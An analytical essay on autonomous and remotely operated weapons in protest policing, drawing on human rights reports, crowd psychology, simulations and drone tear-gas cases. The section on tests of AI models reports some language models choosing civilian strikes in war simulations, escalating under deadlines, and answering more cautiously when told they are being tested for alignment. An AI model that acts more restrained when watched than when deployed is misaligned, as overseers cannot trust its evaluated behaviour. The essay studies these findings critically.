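Human Rights Watch's *A Hazard to Human Rights* (2025) argues at length that a machine could not make these judgements at a protest. The organisation wrote it with a human rights clinic at Harvard Law School and campaigns for a treaty to restrict autonomous weapon systems. The report makes a legal argument about these systems and includes no tests of any machine. Most of it does not apply to a tear gas drone with a human pilot.

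Police may use force only when necessary, and only as much as the threat calls for. To judge this at a protest, they have to consider tone of voice, facial expressions, the mood of the crowd and the history of the dispute. Outward signs can mislead, because people push and shove at assemblies that are not violent, and peaceful marchers may wear hoods or masks for privacy or carry helmets, gas masks and mock weapons as part of their message. If violent counter-protesters attack a peaceful group, police also have to tell who started the fight from who hit back in self-defence. Human Rights Watch argues that nobody could program or train an autonomous weapon in advance for every such situation, and that it would probably confuse attackers with defenders.

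Police officers can often calm a confrontation by talking, because they can appeal to people's reason, emotions and interests. An autonomous weapon that could not do this would use force while other options remained.

The machine's presence may also change how people behave. Someone facing an armed drone may not know what they are expected to do or how to show that they are harmless. They may freeze, panic or run, and the system could then mistake the fear it caused for a threat and treat it as grounds for force.

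### Which objections better technology could answer

The report says in some places that a system might miss important clues "at least at this point", and that "at present" there is little prospect of a system defusing a standoff as a person could. Elsewhere it says, less cautiously, that machines would be unable to do these things. Its evidence better supports the cautious wording.

The difficulty autonomous systems have in reading people's behaviour looks like a limit of current technology. Future systems could combine sound, faces and the previous ten minutes of video, and their error rates would need to be tested. Human Rights Watch argues that a machine without emotions could not predict the emotions of others, which would make the limit permanent. This argument seems weak, because a system might learn the outward signs of panic without feeling any, just as a vet can recognise a frightened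 horse without sharing its fear.

Language models can already hold conversations, and a drone's loudspeaker could carry either a model's voice or a human negotiator's. But a negotiator at a protest usually needs something to offer, such as a different route, more time, or a police line that steps back. For a machine's offers to work, commanders would have to give it the authority to make them and the crowd would have to believe them, and better software would not bring about either.

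More training data would cover more kinds of protest, but some situations would still be unfamiliar, because protesters invent new tactics, costumes and props, partly to surprise people. Tests can measure performance only on the situations their designers thought to include. Officers also face situations they weren't trained for, and they sometimes handle them badly. But a confused officer can often recognize the confusion and ask a colleague, while today's classifiers often assign high confidence to wrong answers.

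Amnesty International's *Autonomous Weapons Systems in Law Enforcement* (2024), a submission to the UN Secretary-General, describes a dilemma that better technology would not remove. Police must keep reassessing a situation to avoid or minimise force. A machine that follows fixed instructions cannot do this. One that constantly adapts to subtle changes in behaviour could, but its operators could no longer predict what it would do, which would put it outside meaningful human control.

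Amnesty argues that although officers are unpredictable too, the law can hold them and their superiors responsible, but not a machine. Unlike one officer's mistake, a flaw in shared software could also affect every drone in a fleet at once. A designer might escape part of the dilemma by letting the software adapt only towards less force, for example by delaying or cancelling a shot that a person has ordered. Unpredictability would then do less damage, although a cancelled shot could leave a victim unprotected. Such a machine would no longer be an autonomous weapon system, because a person would still have to start each use of force.

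The objection from dignity holds that a machine wrongs a person by deciding to hurt them, even when a careful officer would have made the same decision, so lower error rates would not answer it. Human Rights Watch says explicitly that the problem would remain if technology overcame the difficulties of assessing a target. Its discussion concentrates on life-and-death decisions, while Amnesty International also insists on a human decision for less-lethal weapons. That matters more for protests, where police use tear gas far more often than bullets. The objection will not persuade someone who cares only about the number of people hurt, and no experiment could settle that disagreement.

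### What tests of AI models have found

Since 2025, researchers have tested language models, including some that accept video, on tasks close to decisions about force. The tests below cover separate parts of such decisions, mostly in war, and some of the models are already old. None of the tests gives a model a live view of a crowd and asks whether police should act.

Judging whether force is warranted depends partly on working out what happened. In *From Weapons to Events*, Mustafa and Husain (2026) tested AI systems on 27 publicly released recordings from British police body cameras, totalling 118 minutes. The systems had to list events such as handcuffing or the use of a Taser, transcribe the speech, and identify who was speaking. The system that did best on most measures still reported events without support in the recording 13.6 per cent of the time, and it attributed 27.7 per cent of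 utterances to the wrong speaker. At a protest, it would matter a great deal whether an officer or a marcher shouted a threat. The recordings over-represent serious incidents, so the rates may not hold for ordinary police work. But body cameras film from close by and record sound, which makes the task easier in some ways than it would be with drone footage.

Judging whether force is warranted also requires knowing the rules. *ARMOR 2025* (Johns, Jin and colleagues, 2026) tested 21 language models on 519 multiple-choice questions about American military law, rules of engagement and ethics. The models' average scores ranged from about 81 to about 95 per cent. In one question, the model's unit has identified hostile intent during a self-defence operation, and the model must say how much force the rules allow. The question doesn't test whether the model can identify hostile intent itself, which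 is the hard part in a crowd. Models seem to have done worse on questions written for police. *Evaluating LLMs for Police Decision-Making* (Lee, Kim and Kim, 2026) built a test from over 8,000 official documents and found that commercial models struggled, particularly when they had to make recommendations based on the facts of a case.

Models also have to apply the rules when nobody tells them a rule is at stake. *The Law-Following AI Framework* (2025) reports an experiment by Mavi and colleagues, who gave eight models 322 prompts that openly asked for help breaking the laws of war. Most of the models refused over 90 per cent of the prompts. In *Red Lines and Grey Zones in the Fog of War* (2025), Drinkall had three models act for countries in 90 simulated conflicts and choose their own actions. All three attacked civilian targets. LLaMA-3.1 averaged 3.47 civilian strikes per simulation and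 Gemini-2.5 averaged 0.90. The civilian harm the models would accept rose from 16.5 in the early turns to 27.7 in the late ones on a simulated casualty scale.

A protest is more like the second experiment, since nobody labels the unlawful option in advance. The rise in later turns is also worrying for an operation that lasts all evening. However, the experiments simulated wars between states and used models at least a generation older than the current ones.

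A drone might have to run its software on board, where only a smaller model fits. Li, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *WARBENCH*, tested nine models on 136 scenarios based on real conflicts since 1945. The leading commercial models mostly stayed within the law, but small models that could run on a field device broke it in nearly 70 per cent of cases. Performance also dropped sharply when the testers removed information from the scenarios or compressed the models to fit weaker hardware. Reasoning step by step before answering reduced violations, but it takes time that the operator of a drone over a moving crowd may not have.

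Time pressure can greatly change a model's choices. *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) describes simulated nuclear crises scored on a scale where 450 means the use of tactical nuclear weapons and 1,000 means all-out nuclear war. The median of GPT-5.2's highest scores was 175 when the crisis had no fixed end, and 900 when it had a deadline. Claude's median was around 850 in both cases. Nuclear diplomacy is very different from street policing, so these scores don't measure how a model would decide whether to use tear gas, but they do show that a model that is restrained in tests without a deadline can become aggressive when given one.

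The wording of a prompt can also change how a model judges the use of force. Chupilkin (2026), in *Language models judge war differently when tested for alignment*, asked 20 models how willing they were to start a war, on a scale from 0 to 100. Adding a sentence that said this was a test of the model's alignment with human values cut the average from 20.7 to 7.3, and every model's average fell. A police force that bought a system for its good safety scores could therefore get different behaviour on the street, where no such sentence appears.

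*When Do Language Models Endorse Limitations on Human Rights Principles?* (Samway, Takagi and colleagues, 2026) found that instructions could also shift how readily models endorse restricting rights. The study tested 11 models on scenarios in which a government limits a right, some set in emergencies caused by civil unrest. Models endorsed the limits less readily during unrest than after natural disasters, but telling a model to be a staunch defender of government authority, rather than of individual rights, changed its answers substantially. The agency that deploys such a model would normally write those instructions.

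### The case for machine restraint

Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, makes the best-known argument on the other side (Arkin 2015). He thinks autonomous weapons might eventually kill fewer civilians than soldiers do, mainly because soldiers are so bad at avoiding civilian deaths. A soldier who cannot tell whether a distant figure is armed may shoot because he could be killed if he waits. A robot has no life to protect, so its designers can make it wait, move closer for a better look, or take a hit before it fires.

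Arkin adds that a robot would not act out of anger or frustration. It could also avoid "scenario fulfilment", in which people under stress fit new information into the story they already expect. He names this as a factor in the 1988 shooting down of an Iranian airliner by the USS Vincennes, an American warship. Human Rights Watch concedes that machines would not respond in fear or anger, but points out that they would also lack the natural reluctance to hurt another person. Nobody seems to have measured which difference matters more in policing, and the answer may well depend on whether the officer is frightened at the front of a line or calm at a desk.

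Arkin would limit such weapons to narrow missions in high-intensity wars between states, alongside soldiers and with a human override. He rules out counterinsurgencies because they involve too many encounters with civilians. He also supported a moratorium until research had shown whether the benefits were real. Protests consist almost entirely of civilians, so by his conditions they are among the least suitable places to try an autonomous weapon.

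His point about self-protection could still apply to policing. An officer may fire because he believes someone in the crowd is about to attack him, and a drone removes that reason. Whether police then use less force depends on how they use the drone. They could set it to wait longer than any officer would, but they could also use gas sooner and more often, because releasing it from the air puts no officers at risk.

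Police make a more practical version of the argument, that distance gives officers time and spares them from having to shoot in self-defence. That is plausible for a barricaded gunman. But the Berkeley study of camera drones found no evidence of such an effect, and it did not cover armed drones over crowds. Distance also helps much less when the danger is to someone other than an officer. If a counter-protester is beating a marcher, the marcher can be hurt further while the drone waits.

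### The Tudun Biri strike

On 3 December 2023, a Nigerian army drone bombed villagers in Tudun Biri, Kaduna State, who had gathered at night to celebrate the birth of the Prophet Muhammad. Nigeria's emergency management agency counted 85 dead, and other counts exceeded 120. Survivors said a second bomb hit people who had come to help those wounded by the first.

The army had been hunting the armed gangs that Nigerians call bandits. It said troops on an aerial patrol had seen a group of people and mistaken their movements for those of bandits. The army's chief apologised to the village, and in 2024 the military announced that two officers would face a court martial.

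This was a religious gathering in a conflict zone, and by the army's account people made the decision and used a remotely operated weapon. It is still the clearest recorded case of drone operators knowing that they were looking at a group of people but being wrong about why the people were there. Nobody in the village could have hurt the operators, so fear for their own lives can't explain the mistake. Something like scenario fulfilment is a better explanation, since they were looking for bandits and thought they had found some.

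The strike suggests that distance alone doesn't produce restraint, but it doesn't show that a machine would have done better. Software trained to recognise bandits' movements would have had the same ambiguous information, and probably no way to learn that it was a holiday. A phone call to someone in the village might have prevented the attack.

### How force unites a crowd

The victims in Tudun Biri could do little except flee, but protesters can respond. The psychologists Stephen Reicher, Clifford Stott, John Drury and their colleagues argue that people in a crowd act on a shared sense of who "we" are, and that police can change that sense within an afternoon. They reject an older view that people in crowds lose their reason and are easily provoked. That view encouraged police to treat any large crowd as one dangerous mass.

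*The Battle of Westminster* (Reicher, 1996) examines a London student march against student loans in November 1988. Most students saw themselves as ordinary citizens protesting lawfully, and they kept their distance from a small number of radicals. When police blocked the way to Parliament, and later charged on horseback, they treated everyone as a threat. Moderate students then felt they had more in common with the radicals than with the police. *Crowds, Context and Identity* (Stott and Drury, 2000) describes a similar change during the London poll tax riot of March 1990.

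Escalation can begin when police see a few people throwing things and conclude that the whole crowd is hostile. They use force that affects everyone, including people who were standing still or trying to leave. Those people see the force as illegitimate, and they now share a grievance and an opponent with the people throwing things. They become more willing to support resistance, or at least less willing to stop it, and seeing others who feel the same way gives them confidence. The crowd is then more hostile, which seems to confirm the police's original judgment.

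Much of this evidence comes from interviews, observation and video, and people may remember their own side's behaviour too kindly. *Variability in the Collective Behaviour of England Fans at Euro2004* (Stott, Adang and colleagues, 2007) compares places in Portugal that were policed differently during the 2004 European football championship. In the cities that hosted matches, police kept riot squads out of sight, talked to fans and dealt with troublemakers individually, and there was very little disorder among England fans. A different force, which had not adopted this approach, policed the resort of Albufeira, where riots broke out on two nights. Policing may not explain the whole difference, because a beach resort full of bars is unlike a host city in other ways.

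None of this research involved armed drones, but it suggests how they could make matters worse. Gas dropped from above reaches everyone underneath. People cannot ask the drone what they did wrong or see who decided to use it. But a drone could help if its camera let officers pick out the people throwing bottles and leave everyone else alone. The theory is about force that treats a crowd as one body, and does not predict that machines will always inflame people.

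### Epstein's model of civil violence

Joshua Epstein (2002), in *Modeling Civil Violence*, built a computer model that shows how an outbreak can start among people who would each stay quiet alone. Simulated citizens and police move at random around a grid. At each step, a citizen compares their grievance with the risk of acting on it. Grievance is

G = H × (1 − L)

where H is the citizen's hardship, a random number between 0 and 1, and L is the legitimacy of the authorities, which is the same for everyone. The citizen estimates the chance of arrest as

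P = 1 − exp(−k × C/A)

where C is the number of police within view and A is the number of rebelling citizens within view, including the citizen who is deciding. Epstein set k at about 2.3, so that one police officer facing one rebel gives an arrest probability of 0.9. Multiplying P by the citizen's aversion to risk, R, gives the net risk, N. The citizen rebels if

G − N > T

where T is a small threshold, such as 0.1. Police arrest a rebelling citizen whom they can see, and the citizen spends some time in jail.

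A citizen with hardship 0.8 and risk aversion 0.5, in a state with legitimacy 0.5, has a grievance of 0.4. With one officer in view and nobody else rebelling, their net risk is 0.45, so they stay quiet. If four other people nearby are already rebelling, A is 5, and the estimated chance of arrest drops to about 0.37 and the net risk to about 0.18. The citizen's grievance is unchanged but now exceeds the net risk by about 0.22, so they join in.

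In Epstein's simulations, long quiet periods alternated with sudden outbursts. The outbursts began when enough aggrieved citizens happened to gather where police were scarce. A sudden fall in legitimacy caused a bigger outburst than a larger but gradual fall, because police could arrest the most aggrieved citizens one at a time as legitimacy slowly declined.

The model leaves out most of what would matter for a drone. Its police arrest only people who are rebelling, so they never make a mistake, and they have no weapons that hit bystanders. Arrests don't lower legitimacy (L), because the experimenter sets it from outside the model. It is also unclear how to count a drone in the formula, since a drone makes the police more visible but cannot arrest anyone.

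Under these formulas, a misdirected attack could push a citizen to rebel if it lowered legitimacy. If gas lands on peaceful people and L falls from 0.5 to 0.3, the same citizen's grievance rises to 0.56. With one officer and no other rebels in view, grievance now exceeds net risk by 0.11, just above the threshold, so the citizen rebels. Epstein did not run this case, and the size of the fall in L is invented.

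### A simulated protest with police agents

Bui and Mac (2013), in *Toward an Agent Based Distillation Approach for Protesting Crowd Simulation*, simulated a protest in which both police and protesters react to violence. They adapted CROCADILE, a battle simulator, to model a confrontation in a city square. Twenty police armed with plastic bullets, tear gas, water cannon and guns guarded a fence. The protesters were a mix of passive, moderate and aggressive people, some with stones or batons.

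Each simulated person had numerical weights for moving towards opponents, allies or leaders, and some of these changed when the person was hit. Passive protesters who were hit ran away. Aggressive protesters became more aggressive, and their weight for moving towards opponents rose from 0.4 to 0.5. Police who were hit became as likely to fire as the software allowed. Violence by either side could therefore cause more from the other.

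Bui and Mac compared two cases that differed in the protesters' leaders. With moderate leaders, the police held the area, and nobody was hurt or used a weapon. With leaders slightly more eager to confront the police (their tendency to approach was only 0.1 higher), 22 protesters and 8 of the 20 police were wounded, and the police failed to hold the area.

A small change can evidently turn this simulation from calm to fighting, but the result is weak evidence about real protests. Bui and Mac chose the weights by hand and did not compare the outcome with any actual event. They report one set of results for each case, so it isn't clear how much was due to chance. Their protester totals also disagree, with 81 in the setup and 106 in the results. The simulation also has no machines. Drones would change it in at least two ways. An operator who is out of reach would never be "hit", and a detection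 error could trigger force when nobody had attacked.

### A feedback calculation

A much simpler calculation shows when such a loop dies down and when it runs away. Let a "threat signal" be anything that a system or its operator treats as a sign of violence, whether correctly or not. Divide the protest into rounds of, say, five minutes, and assume that

threat signals next round = baseline + gain × signals now

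The baseline is the number of signals that would appear anyway. The gain is the average number of new signals each signal leads to, through the police response and the crowd's reaction to it. The table uses a baseline of 10 and starts with 10 signals in the first round.

| Round | Signals with a gain of 0.6 | Signals with a gain of 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 10 |
| 2 | 16 | 21 |
| 3 | 19.6 | 33.1 |
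| 5 | 23.1 | 61.1 |
| 10 | 24.8 | 159 |
| 20 | 25.0 | 573 |

If the gain is at least 0 but less than 1, the signals settle at the baseline divided by (1 − gain). With the baseline of 10, a gain of 0.6 gives 10 ÷ 0.4 = 25, and a gain of 0.9 gives 100. With a gain of 1.1, the signals grow without limit, and lowering the baseline would only delay this.

If all the feedback comes through police force, the gain is the share of signals that police answer with force multiplied by the number of new signals each use of force produces. Suppose police respond with force to one signal in five. The gain is 0.6 if each response produces three new signals, and 1.1 if it produces 5.5. In the second case, responding to one signal in ten would lower the gain to 0.55, and the signals would settle at about 22. An operator who holds fire more often could therefore stop the escalation without a better detector.

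The signals can multiply even if the crowd doesn't become more violent. People under tear gas run, cover their faces, wave their arms and kick canisters away, and a detector could flag all of these. These false positives would then lead to more force, which would produce more false positives. The growing solidarity that Reicher and Stott describe would add real hostility.

Real protests would not follow the formula for long, because a crowd has a limited number of people, some of them go home, and police run out of gas or change tactics. Force can also disperse people as intended, so each use might produce few new signals or even reduce them. The gain would probably vary by street and by hour.

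No published study appears to have measured this gain for armed drones. Researchers would need timed records of every alarm and every use of force, and would have to compare moments when police used force with similar moments when they held back. A before-and-after comparison would mislead, because police tend to use force when a crowd is already getting worse.

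## Tear gas, projectiles and explosives delivered by remote machines

Israeli and Indian forces have dropped tear gas on protesters from drones, and videos from November 2026 appear to show police doing the same in Albania. In Haiti, security forces have flown explosive drones into crowded neighbourhoods, though to attack gangs, not protests. Wherever the reports describe the controls, a remote operator aimed and released the weapon, so the harm so far comes from human decisions made at a distance. Much of it also comes from physical effects, such as falling metal and drifting gas, which would be the same if software had made the decision.

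### Israel, Gaza and the West Bank

*Lethal in Disguise 2*, a study of crowd-control weapons by the International Network of Civil Liberties Organizations (INCLO) and Physicians for Human Rights, reports that Israeli forces made the first confirmed use of tear gas drones at demonstrations. They flew at least three types during the weekly protests at the Gaza border in 2018. One, the Cyclone, released light aluminium cartridges, which then burned up. Another sprayed gas directly from the aircraft, and a third dropped rubber grenades with metal tops.

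Some of the gas landed far from any fighting. A foreign correspondent saw a drone release it about 500 metres inside Gaza, above a communal tent where women and children were sheltering. A UN commission of inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a field hospital clearly marked with medical insignia. Neither account, as described in the study, shows whether the operators chose those places or misjudged them. Live fire at the same protests killed about 200 Palestinians and injured thousands, but the study gives no separate figure for people hurt by the drones.

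Israeli forces later used the drones in the West Bank, where a photograph from January 2020 shows one dropping canisters on protesters near Ramallah. Police first used them against Israeli citizens in January 2022, at a demonstration by Bedouin in the Negev desert. That April and May, police used them in response to riots at the Al-Aqsa mosque compound in Jerusalem. Photographs show worshippers, including children and elderly people, running in all directions as several capsules fell.

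In September 2022, the Israeli army also installed a remotely operated turret, apparently made by the Israeli company Smart Shooter, at a checkpoint in Hebron. The company's systems use image processing to track and lock on to a target. The army said the turret would fire only sponge bullets during a pilot phase, but it can also fire stun grenades and chemical irritants. The study gives no instance of the turret firing on a crowd.

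The turret is operated remotely, but its software does part of the aiming. None of the gas drones is known to have software that does this. The software should make a shot at a lone person more accurate, but in a crowd its lock could shift to someone else just before the operator fires.

### Shambhu and Chandigarh

Police in the Indian city of Chandigarh say they are the second force in the country to use tear gas drones on protesters. Haryana's police were the first, during a farmers' protest at the Shambhu border crossing in February 2024. "We got the idea to use drones from the Haryana protests," Kanwardeep Kaur, a senior Chandigarh officer, told Hindustan Times.

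On 15 August 2026, India's Independence Day, a group called the Qaumi Insaaf Morcha tried to march into Chandigarh and on to the governor's residence. Police had put up three layers of barricades, and some protesters tied the barricades to tractors and dragged them away. At around 2 p.m. a few people arrived with swords, and police then sent in the drone.

Officials said each grenade weighs about 200 grams and bursts about four seconds after release. The operator stands at a safe distance from the crowd with a clear view of the site. The officials did not explain who decides where the grenade should fall. Police used about 100 tear gas shells that day and threw most of them by hand. They also flew one drone for surveillance and another to make announcements and negotiate with the protesters.

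This account comes almost entirely from the police, and the newspaper itself calls the protesters a "mob". It reports that stones injured at least eight officers but gives no figure for injured protesters.

### Tirana

On 28 November 2026, thousands of people protested in Tirana, Albania, to demand that Prime Minister Edi Rama resign. The protest began peacefully, but a masked group later smashed windows, threw stones and firebombs, and tried to break into Rama's office. Police responded with water cannon, rubber bullets and tear gas. TSN's *Протесты переросли в кровавые стычки* cites a video from an Albanian news site in which a drone drops gas on the crowd. In 24 Ore's *Tymi mbulon sheshin "Skënderbej", policia hedh gaz lotsjellës nga dronët*, the journalist Eni Ferhati reported that drones dropped six canisters, returned to the terraces of ministry buildings for six more, and flew back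 over the protesters.

UNN's *In Albania, security forces used drones to drop tear gas grenades* (2026) noted soon afterwards that officials had not confirmed the drops. The videos and reporters' accounts agree well enough that the drops very likely happened. Nobody has reported who chose where the canisters fell.

ATV's *Невјероватне сцене из Тиране* (2026) reported an early total of 30 injured, including nine police officers, 12 protesters, six media workers and three bystanders. The health ministry later reported 47, and UNN cited local media reports of 61. These totals cover the whole clash, so they don't show how many people the drones hurt. Albania's journalists' association said that rubber bullets, water cannon or tear gas grenades had hit several reporters, according to Kosmo's *Polizei setzt Tränengas-Drohnen ein* (2026), but officers could have thrown the grenades by hand instead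 of dropping them from drones. Protesters brought down at least one of the drones and smashed it in the street.

Reports of an earlier student protest in Tirana disagree on what the drone was for and why it came down. Mesazhi's *Policia përdor dron për të hedhur gaz lotsjellës ndaj protestuesve* describes a drone suspected of dropping tear gas that lost control and crashed. Radio Nacional's *Protestuesit rrëzojnë dronin e policisë, hidhet gaz lotsjellës dhe ujë me piper* seems to describe the same crash, but says protesters brought down a drone that police were using to monitor them. Both outlets report that police on the ground used tear gas and water on the students straight afterwards.

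In March, Albania's ombudsman had already criticised the lack of protocols for tear gas, following an opposition protest eight months before the drone drops (People's Advocate of Albania, *Preliminary Report Of The People's Advocate On The Development Of The Protest*, 2026).

### Explosive drones in Haiti

A task force set up by Haiti's prime minister has attacked criminal gangs with explosive drones since 1 March 2025. Human Rights Watch's *Haiti* (2026) reviewed data on 141 operations up to 21 January 2026, which killed at least 1,243 people and injured 738. The dead included at least 17 children, and 43 adults who were reportedly not gang members. Human Rights Watch knows of no other place where security forces have repeatedly used such drones in law enforcement.

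Vectus Global, a private military company, supports the task force. Its pilots wear closed goggles and see the drone's view until it explodes, according to Il Post's *Come funziona la campagna con i droni esplosivi contro le gang* (2026). The operators control both the flight and the weapon, so the drones are remotely operated weapons.

On 20 September 2025, a drone exploded near a sports complex in the Simon Pelé neighbourhood of Port-au-Prince, where a gang leader was about to hand out presents to children to mark his birthday. Human Rights Watch found that the blast killed ten people who did not belong to the gang, nine of them children aged 3 to 12. *Is Haiti Becoming The Caribbean's First Drone War Zone?* (News Americas, 2026) reported that doctors described traumatic amputations, complex fractures and fragment wounds. Live video evidently did not prevent the deaths, but it is not known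 whether the operator saw the children and attacked anyway, failed to see them, or missed the intended target.

About 5 per cent of the dead, 60 people, are known not to have been gang members, but that count is probably too low. Residents of neighbourhoods that gangs control depend on them for food and money, and a bystander who dies near a gang member can easily be recorded as a member too. Gang members and relatives of victims told Il Post that the drones had killed hundreds of civilians. Gang members have reasons to give a high number, so the true figure is uncertain.

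The average operation killed 8.8 people. Il Post treats the figures as deaths per drone and contrasts them with Ukraine, where an explosive drone usually kills one person. But an operation could involve several drones, so the comparison may exaggerate the difference. The newspaper plausibly attributes the difference to Port-au-Prince being crowded, while much of the front line in Ukraine is deserted.

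The drones have had some success against the gangs. A clergyman who has lived in Haiti for many years told Il Post that they helped police capture a mountain checkpoint near Kenscoff, an area where gangs had killed 164 civilians in July and August 2026. But he doubted that the police had enough people to hold the areas they had recently taken. The campaign was continuing in November, and soldiers from El Salvador had joined it with their own explosive drones. Three of those soldiers died in an accident while handling one of the drones.

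### A falling grenade

A canister can injure someone before it releases any gas. If a drone drops an object from height h, and air resistance is ignored,

fall time = √(2h/g)

impact speed = √(2gh)

impact energy = mgh

where m is the mass and g is the acceleration due to gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. The table applies these formulas to a grenade of the weight given by the Chandigarh police. The last column shows how far a person walking at 1.5 metres per second would move during the fall.

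| Height | Fall time | Impact speed | Impact energy | Distance walked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 m | 1.4 s | 14 m/s | 20 J | 2.1 m |
| 20 m | 2.0 s | 20 m/s | 39 J | 3.0 m |
| 30 m | 2.5 s | 24 m/s | 59 J | 3.7 m |
| 60 m | 3.5 s | 34 m/s | 118 J | 5.2 m |

Without air resistance, the grenade would land with about the energy of a baseball thrown at 100 kilometres per hour if dropped from 30 metres. Air resistance would reduce this to about 39 joules for a canister that falls on its side, with a cross-section of 50 square centimetres and a drag coefficient of 1.

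The FAA's injury limits for drones allow a rough comparison. Most drones that fly regularly over open-air assemblies must be unable to injure anyone more severely than a rigid object delivering 11 foot-pounds, or about 15 joules. A second category has a limit of 25 foot-pounds, or about 34 joules, and may not fly over such assemblies. The grenade exceeds both limits when dropped from 30 metres, even after allowing for air resistance. The limits reflect the risk a regulator will accept from a falling aircraft, not the energy needed to break a skull. Injury also depends on the object's shape and where it hits. The calculation does not apply to the Cyclone's cartridges, which are designed to burn up.

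Falling objects tend to hit heads and shoulders. Seen from above, a person's shoulders cover roughly 0.12 square metres and the head about 0.024. With four people per square metre, a canister that falls at a random point has nearly a 50 per cent chance of hitting someone and about a 10 per cent chance of hitting a head. For a load of six, as in Tirana, the chance that at least one hits a head is about 45 per cent. Some people would see the canisters and dodge, which lowers the risk, but a tight crowd leaves them little room. People who look up at the noise of the drone also expose their eyes.

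Aiming at one person doesn't help much from that height. By the time the grenade lands, a walking target has moved 3.7 metres. A circle of that radius holds about 85 people at a density of two per square metre, and the grenade could hit any of them. A half-second delay from the video and the operator's reaction would add 0.75 metres to the distance the target moves.

### Where the gas goes

Tear gas irritates the eyes, skin and airways. People exposed to it in the open usually want to get away, and it matters a great deal whether they can. Jamil Dakwar of the American Civil Liberties Union called tear gas "an indiscriminate weapon" in TRT World's *These are the weapons US police are using against protesters*, because it affects people whether they are healthy or sick, peaceful or violent.

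An officer who throws a grenade by hand can usually reach only the front of a crowd, so the people there can retreat towards the back. A drone can drop gas anywhere, including between the crowd and its way out. If police barricades close off the front as well, people have to stay in the gas or run through it. *Lethal in Disguise 2* warns that gas from above may cause chaos where police want an orderly dispersal, and that drones could outmanoeuvre people trying to leave.

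*Tear Gassing by Remote Control* (Crowley, 2015) notes that the harm from these chemicals depends on dose and exposure time. They normally have low lethality, but large quantities or use in confined spaces can cause serious injury or death, particularly among vulnerable people. The inhaled dose is roughly proportional to the concentration multiplied by the time. Someone who needs five minutes to escape instead of one breathes in five times as much at the same concentration. If six canisters also make the gas six times as concentrated, the dose is 30 times as high. In the open, wind would dilute the gas and reduce that figure considerably.

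Drones also make it easier to expose people to tear gas repeatedly. If each round trip in Tirana had taken ten minutes, one drone could have dropped 36 canisters in an hour. Its operator would not have known how much gas people at a given spot had already inhaled.

Wind spreads tear gas to people who were not the target, even when the drone hovers directly above those who were. A breeze of 3 metres per second carries the gas 180 metres in a minute, far enough to reach a side street or a first-aid post.

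A remote operator may also fail to notice when someone needs help. INCLO and Physicians for Human Rights, which published the study *New Frontiers*, object on its web page that without an officer present, nobody can judge in person how much force to use, when, and on whom. A camera can replace some of that judgement, and a good zoom lens may show a collapsed person more clearly than an officer in a gas mask could see them. But the picture gets worse each time a drone drops gas. 24 Ore reported that smoke covered the centre of Tirana while the drones were still flying. An officer in the street can also hear someone choking and call a medic, while the operator of a drone without a microphone has only the picture.

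### Police claims and the medical evidence

Pushpendra Kumar, Chandigarh's inspector general of police, told Hindustan Times that drones place tear gas shells more accurately and that the operator can turn the drone back "if we feel civilians may be harmed". But *Lethal in Disguise 2* calls the weapon "inherently inaccurate". Neither source gives measurements of how far canisters landed from their intended targets.

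They may also mean different things by accuracy. A hovering drone can probably put a canister closer to a chosen spot than an officer throwing over a barricade, especially when the crowd is standing still. That helps if police want to keep gas away from a hospital entrance, for example, but it does not let them gas a man with a sword and spare the people around him. The option to turn back is an advantage over a grenade launcher, but it ends when the drone releases the canister. It also depends on the operator recognising who is a civilian, and almost everyone at a protest is one.

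Kumar also claims that drones protect officers, partly because a headwind cannot blow the gas back at the person who releases it. This is plausible for the drone's operator, but police in Chandigarh still threw most of the shells by hand, which kept many officers within reach of stones. Drones would have to replace most of those throws before they could greatly reduce police injuries. Kumar said his force would use the drone only in exceptional cases where officers risk injury.

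Medical evidence on drone-delivered gas is scarce. *Lethal in Disguise 2* describes the risks as still unclear and relies mainly on what doctors know about the same chemicals and canisters when officers throw or fire them. It warns that canisters falling from a height can hit with greater force, that they can strike the head and eyes, and that drones can drop them without warning. These are reasonable inferences, and the calculation above supports the first two. An announcement drone like the one in Chandigarh could partly address the third if police used it to warn of each drop and people had time to move.

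Injuries from drones themselves are better documented. The study cites a 2021 review that found more than 3,700 drone-related visits to US emergency departments between 2015 and 2020. Cuts made up 72 per cent of the injuries, and 24 per cent of all injuries were to the head. Among injuries to the arms and hands, those to the fingers were the most common, which suggests that many of the patients had been handling the aircraft, so the review is little help in judging the danger to a crowd. A drone that can lift 7 to 8 kilograms, as Chandigarh's can, would do far more damage if it fell than the grenades it carries.

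### Where the products are heading

Companies were selling such devices well before police used them on protesters. Crowley's survey covered gas dispensers fixed inside buildings, systems for clearing outdoor areas, automatic grenade launchers, launchers that fire several projectiles at once, ground robots and drones. Its cover photograph shows the Cyclone at a Paris trade fair in November 2015, less than three years before Israeli forces were using it over Gaza.

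Some of the devices needed no operator to release their contents. Crowley distinguishes "man in the loop" systems, in which a person must authorise the gas, from those that release it automatically when a target sets them off. The Intercept's article on the survey mentions a German machine that releases tear gas when it detects a possible robbery. It is arguably an autonomous weapon system, though a very crude one because anyone in the room becomes a target.

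Crowley worried that work on remote gas devices could contribute to more capable autonomous weapons. To the extent that the crude trigger works, it does so because nobody should be in a closed bank at night. In a public square, a sensor that detects people would go off constantly. A company that wanted to automate gas drones for protests would need a violence detector, and the experiments on aerial images suggest that such detectors do not yet work reliably over crowds. Crowley thought some remote delivery devices could be useful to police under strict regulation, but that others were unsuitable for law enforcement in any circumstances.

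Researchers at the Russian interior ministry's police academy in Volgograd have patented a quadcopter designed for rallies, Klops reported in February 2026, citing the news agency TASS. The drone would detect unauthorised gatherings, warn participants through a loudspeaker and, if necessary, use pepper spray on them. The patent also proposes using it to guard buildings and scare off aggressive animals. It describes remote control, so a person would presumably decide when to spray. A patent does not show that anyone has built the drone or that it works.

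The stated purpose is troubling even with a person in charge. A camera cannot show whether a rally has a permit, so the operator or the software would have to check a list of approved events. A gathering without a permit may also be entirely peaceful. Linking the detection of unauthorised rallies to a pepper spray weapon makes it easy to punish people for lacking a permit, when the reason for using force should be that someone is in danger.

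CBS News' *Schools are testing pepper-spraying, strobe-flashing drones to stop shooters* (2026) reported in July that several US schools in Colorado, Florida and Georgia would start the academic year with drones from Mithril Defense. Pilots at the company's headquarters in Austin, Texas, fly the drones through hallways at up to 50 miles per hour to find an attacker, and can use pepper spray and strobe lights. The company says the drones can act against a shooter within seconds.

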